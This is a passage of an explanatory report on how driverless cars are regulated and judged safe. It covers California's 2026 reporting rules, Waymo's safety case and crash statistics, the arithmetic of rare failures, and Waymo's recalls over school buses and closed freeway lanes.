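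Trends within one fleet can also be informative if its routes and its drivers' instructions stay roughly the same. In the reports that Robohub discussed, Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000, which is a real improvement if those conditions held. Nuro's fell from 2,044 to 646 between 2024 and 2025, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and Lucid, so a different vehicle or harder tests may explain the drop. Small counts make these figures less certain. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so chance alone gives its underlying miles per disengagement a 95 percent interval of about 39,000 to 99,000.

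A single disengagement can matter more than the annual rate. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly paper, federal investigators found that the driving software had shut itself down within the 2.5 seconds before the crash, because a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The switch out of autonomous mode was itself the hazard, but an annual total would have counted it as one disengagement among many. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

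### The reports that companies file now

California's DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Stakeholders, presumably mostly companies, had asked for the change to avoid the work of reporting such takeovers. They stood to benefit, but the example of the two fleets suggests they had a point.

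In place of disengagements, companies now report *system failures*, meaning malfunctions that keep the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV's testing rules require companies to report every takeover made in response to a system failure during testing, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This stops companies from using their own simulations to drop failures from the count, but they still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Nothing broke in the Tempe crash, so if the safety driver had taken over in time, Uber could have argued that there was no system failure to report. The DMV might have disagreed, since the definition extends to "degraded" performance. Takeovers where nothing has broken are the most useful for finding unknown-unsafe scenarios, and the new definition may leave them out.

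Reports on hard braking partly fill the gap. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, a company must report each time a test car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared (about half the force of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by 7 mph or more. The company must also report what the software identified as the reason for braking, and "no recognized object" is an allowed answer. These reports would include the car in ISO's example, which braked for a road sign, but not Uber's car, whose software failed to brake.

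A *vehicle immobilization* occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The company reports how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. According to the California State Assembly paper, such stops had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and news reports. The paper gives San Francisco's blackout of December 2025 as an example.

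Companies file these reports monthly during testing, along with their mileage. Companies in commercial service must also report system failures, immobilizations, crashes and miles, though not hard braking. This closes the largest gap in the old system. But anyone can still divide the new counts by the miles driven, and companies that drive easy routes will still look better than they should.

### The miles and the argument

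Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and the testing rules, a company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. It then needs 50,000 driverless miles before it can apply to offer a driverless commercial service. For trucks and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds, each figure is 500,000, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. The company must drive these miles throughout the intended ODD. To add a new area or type of road later, it needs another 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles.

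The rules set no limit on the number of failures during these 50,000 miles, and the distance is too short to rule out rare hazards even if no failures occur. The mileage is an entry requirement, and most of the argument for safety has to come from other evidence.

It is supposed to come from the safety case, which a company must now describe whenever it applies for a testing or deployment permit. Under the California DMV's definition, the case must show that the company's engineering has ensured that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. This is a claim about an outcome, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. The company has to describe its evidence on five subjects:

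- functional safety, which concerns failures of parts
- safety of the intended function, the subject of ISO 21448
- the safety of the AI
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, such as how the company runs its fleet

It must also address 14 elements, or explain why any of them does not apply. Some describe the vehicle and its use, including the ODD and any changes to the base vehicle, which were what worried PACCAR about Aurora's truck. Others cover how the company maintains its vehicles, investigates incidents and prevents misuse. Some companies use remote assistants, people elsewhere who advise a driverless car or give it new goals without driving it. These companies must state the average and maximum delay on the connection and how they tested that their operations can tolerate those delays.

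The rules are vaguer about unknown-unsafe scenarios. A company's description of its testing "may include" how the company covers them, so it could apparently leave this out. None of the 14 elements requires a list of unresolved defeaters either. A company could therefore write something under every heading and still produce the kind of document Kelly complained about, with hardly any argument in it.

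Much depends on the DMV's judgment. The DMV has ten business days to check that an application is complete, and then reviews its substance. It may consult outside experts and ask for more information. It must approve a testing application that is "sufficient" and meets all the requirements, but the law firm Covington points out that the DMV decides what is sufficient and that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The rules also do not prescribe a safety standard because, according to the DMV, no single standard covers the field. Each company must instead say which standards it followed.

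This is a real improvement on Aurora's situation in Texas, because someone outside the company can refuse. It also goes further than the federal system, in which companies may publish a safety self-assessment and the regulator doesn't approve or comment on it. But the DMV asks for a description of the evidence, not the evidence itself, which it considers potentially too "technical and voluminous". In the case of Uber's safety drivers, a reviewer would have had to know to ask for the video recordings.

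The DMV also deleted the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, on the grounds that a company must keep refining the case throughout the system's life.

### Partial bans

Before 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly paper.

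The new rules allow the DMV to order such a cut. It can also limit a company's operating hours or shrink its ODD, for example by excluding an area, a type of road or certain weather. It can require a test driver or support person in the car under certain conditions, which restores human oversight only where the argument for doing without it has failed. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose restrictions immediately. The company may demand a hearing, and it can have a restriction lifted by submitting data that show how it fixed the problem.

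In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's robotaxis had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The order did not cover city streets. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Under the old rules, the DMV could only have taken away Waymo's permit or asked it to stay off the freeways.

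## Waymo's crash record and the limits of counting miles

Waymo is no longer allowed to use California's freeways, but it has the longest record in the United States of driving with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. Per mile, they have had far fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same places. The record is still too short to settle whether the same is true of deaths. Waymo had hardly any of this record when it opened its service to the public in 2020, so it had to justify the launch some other way.

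### How Waymo approves a launch

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides the hazards this claim covers into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the base vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives. Operational hazards come from how the company runs the service, including its remote assistants and depots.

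*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new version of its driving system. Six mostly concern how Waymo develops and monitors the system: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks against written requirements, bug handling, tracking of remaining risks, and monitoring in service. The other six concern how the car drives: collision avoidance, the predicted collision rate, blocking traffic, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the most severe crashes.

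Some of these criteria address problems that came up in Uber's and California's testing. To predict the collision rate, Waymo's engineers add real collisions to those that occur when they simulate what would have happened in near misses, and compare the total with a human rate. California's disengagement reports lacked this estimate. In the collision avoidance tests, other road users create a danger, and the engineers compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. For severe crashes, they also track how often they discover new kinds of dangerous scenario. If discoveries become rare, few common hazards remain in the unknown-unsafe group, although many rare ones still may.

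Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) notes that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. Outsiders can therefore learn that Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with a human one, but not how much lower its rate must be. Senior staff weigh the twelve results together without a formula. One failed criterion seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked releases.

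The expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new release, a steering committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects it. The board also decides which weather and roads to include, how quickly to update the fleet, and how many miles it may drive in each city. If the software proves more dangerous than predicted, the cap on miles limits how many people it can hurt before Waymo notices.

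The safety case argues that this procedure, if Waymo follows it, leads to acceptably safe releases. Waymo can reuse the argument for each new version, but a reader has to trust that the company applied the procedure properly each time. The team that writes the case is separate from the experts who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. This is more separation than Aurora has publicly described, but all of these people work for Waymo.

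### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's published comparison covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
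| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals here are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly. Waymo shows that this makes almost no difference. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the robotaxis' smaller mileage.

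The middle column is harder to get right than the first. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because some parts are more dangerous than others. They also raise the human injury figure, since about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected 1,024 injury crashes would fall to about 700 and the reduction to 74 percent.

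Researchers also have to count crashes the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own car's mileage, so it compares its rate with the human rate per driver, which here is one crash per 100 miles. Comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make a robotaxi that crashes exactly as often as people do seem to crash twice as often.

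An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result by a different method. The researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and studied crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to federal regulators, while human drivers often don't report minor damage. The researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent of the crashes.

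The researchers counted 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent (68 to 89 percent). Deciding which crashes to include was subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, whose rate it puts at 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27, and correcting that for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, raises it only to about 1.9. The same correction makes the two studies' human rates nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the San Francisco gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's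 gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but even against the regional figure of 1.9, its own rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent lower.

Results for smaller groups of crashes are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3 percent above the human rate, but this figure is based on only two crashes. They also found its cars 91 percent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40 percent less likely to be hit from behind. The second result could be chance, as its interval just includes no difference. Waymo's larger data set shows a clear 48 percent drop in injury crashes between a leading and a following vehicle, but this is smaller than the 96 percent drop at intersections. A self-driving car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

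### Objections to the comparison

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or racing. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" "an unlivable standard", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the human rate does not make a car safe. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on today's roads. It would like to compare its cars with taxi drivers or sober drivers, but nobody publishes enough data on how far those groups drive and how often they crash. The missing comparison matters for replacing an overseer because a robotaxi replaces a working driver, who is presumably sober more often than the average motorist.

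Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and insurance data help show how much this matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. The figures were 88 and 92 percent compared with all cars, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference in claims.

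A third difference is that robotaxis often drive empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues consider this a bias in the injury figures. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

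Both studies depend on Waymo for mileage, since no national rule requires companies to report it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check because it doesn't need mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, and its results agree with the reductions Waymo reports at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. However, the mix doesn't show the overall crash rate, and it would be the same if a company misstated its mileage.

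### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are rare enough that even a very good record takes a long time to become convincing. Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 percent of the time:

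(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* miles without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. (The same rule applies to an LLM agent's tasks or nights of work. The invented company that wanted to lose a needed file no more than once in ten years would need thirty years without a loss.)

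Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in their 2016 study *Driving to Safety*. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

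Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to 275 million, but they include fatal crashes. In early 2025 one of its cars was in a multi-car crash in San Francisco, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was waiting for a pedestrian, and another car hit the rider and drove off. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) attributes this account to Waymo. In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*), but Dallas is not among the five areas in the comparison.

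The national rate is a poor match for city streets, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Away from freeways in the regions they studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. It was in at least two and probably no more than three, because Waymo counts three crashes with serious injuries or worse, including the fatal ones, though it leaves out any crash for which it cannot get the police report. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

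That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, and the regional human rate includes faster roads than the ones Waymo mostly uses. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical finding on deaths. The institute's study recorded no deaths, but it had even less data. A fleet with the human death rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording none over those 50 million miles.

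The much stronger result for serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. But a system could avoid nearly all ordinary serious crashes and still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats all the miles as a test of one unchanging driver, but Waymo has replaced its software many times. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million miles through March 2026, which implies about 50 million in the following three months. Even if a single release drove all of those without a death, its death rate, judged on those miles alone, could still be as high as 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. To use the older miles as evidence, someone has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as its predecessors, because updates usually improve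 software but occasionally break something that used to work.

The test miles must also resemble the miles the cars will drive later. Analysts quoted by Quartz noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. The five areas get hardly any snow, so the 271 million miles driven there are very little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in winter in Denver, where Waymo is preparing to operate.

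The miles are also not fully independent. Human drivers make separate mistakes, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. If an update makes the cars misread a certain kind of barrier, hundreds of them can make the same mistake on the same evening. The fleet's record can look excellent until that happens, and counting each car's miles separately overstates how varied the test was.

### Why testing alone is not enough

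Littlewood and Strigini set out the general problem in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For systems such as flight controls, the target is often no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a single test aircraft would need to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to show that a system meets this target. If someone starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, they should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at only one half. Confidence that it will survive much longer than that has to come from something other than the test.

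At an average of 30 mph, human driving results in about one death per three million hours. That target is some 300 times less demanding than the aviation figure, so a large fleet can hope to demonstrate it by driving, but a developer still can't do so before launch.

Prior evidence can reduce the number of miles of test driving needed. Suppose, for simplicity, that a new driving system is either exactly as deadly as the average driver or ten times safer. If both are equally likely beforehand, it takes about 300 million miles without a death to bring the chance of the more dangerous version down to 5 percent. If simulations, track tests and analysis have already made the safer version 90 percent likely, about 76 million miles are enough, and if they have made it 95 percent likely, no miles are needed.

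As the last case shows, enough confidence in an argument can replace the road test entirely, but any mistake in the argument then carries over into the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify a strong enough prior belief for the most demanding targets. Waymo does have the right kind of evidence to support a prior belief about its cars. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put simulated Waymos in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the study covered only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not uncover new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

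### Permission came before the statistics

When Waymo applied for a permit to run driverless cars, it cited 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. It was already running cars without test drivers around Phoenix. An average human has about a 95 percent chance of driving 5 million miles without a death, so the road miles were almost no evidence about the rate of fatal crashes. Waymo's public service and the first useful statistics came later.

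| Date | Driverless miles | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, public launch in Phoenix | 74,000 that year | Almost nothing: at the human rate, about a one-in-ten chance of an injury crash |
| February 2023 | 1 million | Two crashes of the kind people report to police, where human drivers would have had about four; luck could easily explain the difference |
| 2024 | 7.1 million | 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
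| June 2026 | 271.3 million | A clear reduction in serious injuries, but not yet in deaths |

The 2020 mileage comes from Teoh and colleagues, the two crashes from Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), and the 2024 result from Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* recounts. A convincing comparison of injuries came about four years after the public launch. Waymo could not have waited for that comparison before removing the driver, because it required data from driverless miles.

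Waymo therefore had to rely on the argument to justify the launch. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company planned to check the argument afterwards, by monitoring whether its cars met the measures it had used to approve the launch. So far the crash record supports that approval, at least for the streets where Waymo collected it. The record also gives some reason to trust the same procedure when Waymo enters another city with similar streets.

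Each new setting, though, partly returns Waymo to its position in 2020. Its crash comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it had to rely on tests, simulation and judgement when it decided to drive there. Those did not prevent the construction-zone incidents that led to California's ban.

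## Waymo's recalls over school buses and freeway work zones

Waymo's crash record was already good when its cars began driving past stopped school buses in autumn 2025 and into closed freeway lanes the following spring. Each time, Waymo found a cause, changed the software and recalled the fleet, but its cars later made the same kind of mistake.

### Cars that moved off too soon

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped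 school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of it from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that they had done the same thing before.

Austin's school district counted at least 19 illegal passes. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, someone had to see a pass happen for it to be reported. The true number of passes across Waymo's cities is therefore unknown.

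Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way. The features had not caused this behaviour before that release.

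Waymo says its own field monitoring found the first known event, also on 22 September. That car slowed to 5 mph and carried on, whereas the one in NHTSA's account stopped first, so these may be two different events. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October while looking into a rise in such passes. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next scheduled release, and it reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November.

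By then Waymo's cars had collected 12 citations for this behaviour in about seven weeks. At 2 million miles a week, that is one citation per roughly 1.2 million miles. A 100,000-mile road test of the new release would have had about an 8 percent chance of producing a citation, and a somewhat higher chance of producing an uncited pass. A test built around school buses would have been much more likely to reveal the problem, and Koopman recommends that developers put special effort into such a test early in the design.

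Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the new software, so the recall was a formal admission of a defect and nobody had to bring a car in. When Waymo announced it, the company cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure may well be right, but an average over all pedestrians is almost no evidence of the risk to children stepping out from behind a bus.

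The fix did not stop the violations. Koopman counted two failed fixes and made a rough estimate that Waymo's record on passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also reports that only 2 percent of drivers caught by Austin's cameras reoffend. Some of Waymo's later violations may have had a different cause from the original ones, since one in January 2026 followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

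A stopped school bus is a very familiar traffic scenario, and Waymo had written software to handle it. But the company apparently did not know how one part of that software would behave once another part changed. The unknown-unsafe scenario was therefore the narrow case in which a car calculated that it was blocking a stopped bus. Waymo knew about this case from October 2025, so when its cars passed stopped buses after that, the cause was a known problem that it had not solved.

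### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. About five months later, its cars began entering work zones. Waymo's first freeway recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), is the source for the spring events below. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) are the sources for the autumn, and both describe a second filing.

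| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs into planned work zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area, between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June | | Waymo updates the software and begins returning to freeways |
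| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries, into lanes closed off with cones | California bans Waymo from its freeways two days later, and Waymo leaves all US freeways |

The 13 spring entries are a minimum, because Waymo's committee also considered "other events" that the filing does not list. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by a passenger in one of the May cars, who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and drove away from the police.

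Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the work zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with a driving system dating back to March 2022, and Waymo did not blame any particular release. The problem seems to have come from older software that Waymo had begun to use much more on freeways, whereas the school bus problem came from new software on familiar streets.

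The June update improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one anyway. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, though Barmann reported that Bay Area rides were only about to return at the end of July.

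By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. On 5 November three of them drove into a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day another tried to overtake police who were running a "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). California's DMV concluded that Waymo's earlier corrective measures had not worked. Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November, for 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events that autumn.

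Waymo's response got slower in one respect. Its safety committee met the day after the five entries of 19 April, though nine days after the first entry. In May it met the day after the seven entries. In the autumn, eight entries occurred over five weeks before the November software update, and the state, rather than Waymo, took the cars off the freeway. The filing on the spring events does not name who first noticed them.

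Cones and closure signs are also common, and the Phoenix closures had been planned in advance. Waymo may not have foreseen that its software would drive between cones to avoid another hazard. But it knew by June, so most of the autumn entries were failures on a known problem. The traffic break was closer to a surprise. Hogan was also baffled on first encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

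### Taking the cars out of the situation

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep, and the car slowed but kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet flooded, higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the filing in May.

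Keeping the car off the road when floods are likely restricts its operational design domain (ODD). This has a large advantage over a software fix because nobody needs to understand the fault first. Engineers may take weeks to find out why a car drives into water, and their correction may be wrong or break something else. The restriction takes a day, and its effect doesn't depend on how well the car handles water.

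Keeping cars away from a danger works only if the company can tell beforehand where the danger will be. Freeways are easy to avoid because they are on the map. Floods are harder, since a forecast covers a wide area and a blocked drain may flood one street on a day of ordinary rain. School buses move around, but they keep regular hours. Koopman reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking to avoid buses, but as far as he knew it did neither.

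That refusal looks bad compared with Waymo's response to the flood. The company restricted its service within hours of a single event with an empty car, but not after its cars repeatedly passed near children. One likely reason is the number of trips it would lose. Avoiding a few wet roads loses some trips on some days, while pausing service when school buses run would take the cars off the streets during parts of the busiest hours, five days a week.

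The freeway restriction can also make trips much slower. According to Aguilar Prieto, Waymo had used freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. These are all large areas, where a trip without freeways can take a long time. Freeways also generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so sending the same passengers by surface roads may add ordinary crashes while it prevents work-zone entries.

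Keeping driverless cars off freeways also prevents Waymo from collecting the driverless freeway miles that would justify lifting the restriction. Potter reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it had returned to human oversight there. It could not do so everywhere, because Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the California order also covered testing. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

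Some situations can arise in too many places to exclude from the ODD. On the day of the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another about police officers who direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's signal, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. Officers may direct traffic at any intersection where the lights have failed, so Waymo could not have kept its cars away from them by narrowing the ODD, short of ending the service.

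### Why fixing one surprise at a time may not be enough

Hogan expects developers to work through such situations as they come, "recall by recall", much as human drivers do. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this approach may never make a car safe enough. Each kind of rare situation hardly matters alone, but there may be so many kinds that a car meets one quite often. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Fixing the kinds that have already turned up would leave most of the others in place.

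Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new driving system mishandles 11,110 kinds of situation. Ten are fairly common, 100 are ten times rarer, 1,000 are a hundred times rarer, and 10,000 are a thousand times rarer. Engineers fix each kind the first time a car meets it.

| How often each kind turns up | Kinds at the start | Left after 10 million miles | Left after 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
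| Once in 1 million miles | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 10 million miles | 100 | 37 | 0 |
| Once in 100 million miles | 1,000 | 905 | 368 |
| Once in 1 billion miles | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,048 |
| **Average miles between surprises** | **25,000** | **44,000** | **79,000** |

The first 10 million miles lead to about 270 fixes, and the next 90 million lead to about 1,400 more. Each stretch almost doubles the distance between surprises. At the start, the four rows contribute equally to the danger. After 100 million miles, nearly three-quarters of the remaining danger comes from the bottom row, where each kind of surprise is so rare that the fleet would probably have to drive hundreds of millions more miles to find it.

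Even this is too optimistic, because in the example every fix works immediately and breaks nothing else. Waymo's fixes for school buses and work zones did not fully work, and its September update introduced a new fault.

Koopman concludes that a self-driving car has to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely, even if nobody has foreseen that situation. Part of Waymo's June update took this approach by making cars slow down whenever they might be in a work zone, which gives some protection even in zones unlike any the developers have seen. The car in the flood detected the water but did not respond adequately, since it kept driving.

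The first of two good objections to the argument is that a surprise doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding collisions that the traffic break probably wouldn't have ended too badly, and a reader commenting on Koopman's post asks whether some failures in rare cases are acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries. That would be a strong point if the choice were between Waymo's whole service and none of it, but Waymo can keep most of the benefit while avoiding the situations its cars handle badly. Work crews also rely on drivers to respect the cones, and a car's general ability to avoid collisions gives them little protection when it comes through at speed.

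The second objection is that the tail may not be so heavy. If the invented system had only the problems in the first two rows, 100 million miles would remove practically all of them. Nobody can directly observe how heavy a real system's tail is, but a list of the surprises so far gives a clue. The same question applies to software agents, which face a much wider range of situations.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of surprise

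The clue is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. It gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded yet:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (all events seen)

With invented numbers again, suppose a robotaxi company logs 200 surprises in a month and sorts them by kind.

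| How often the company saw each kind | Kinds | Events |
|---|---|---|
| More than five times | 5 | 150 |
| Two to five times | 10 | 30 |
| Once | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **35** | **200** |

The estimate is 20 ÷ 200, so about 10 percent of the next surprises should be of a new kind, even though the company already knows of 35 kinds. If all 35 had turned up several times, the estimate would be zero.

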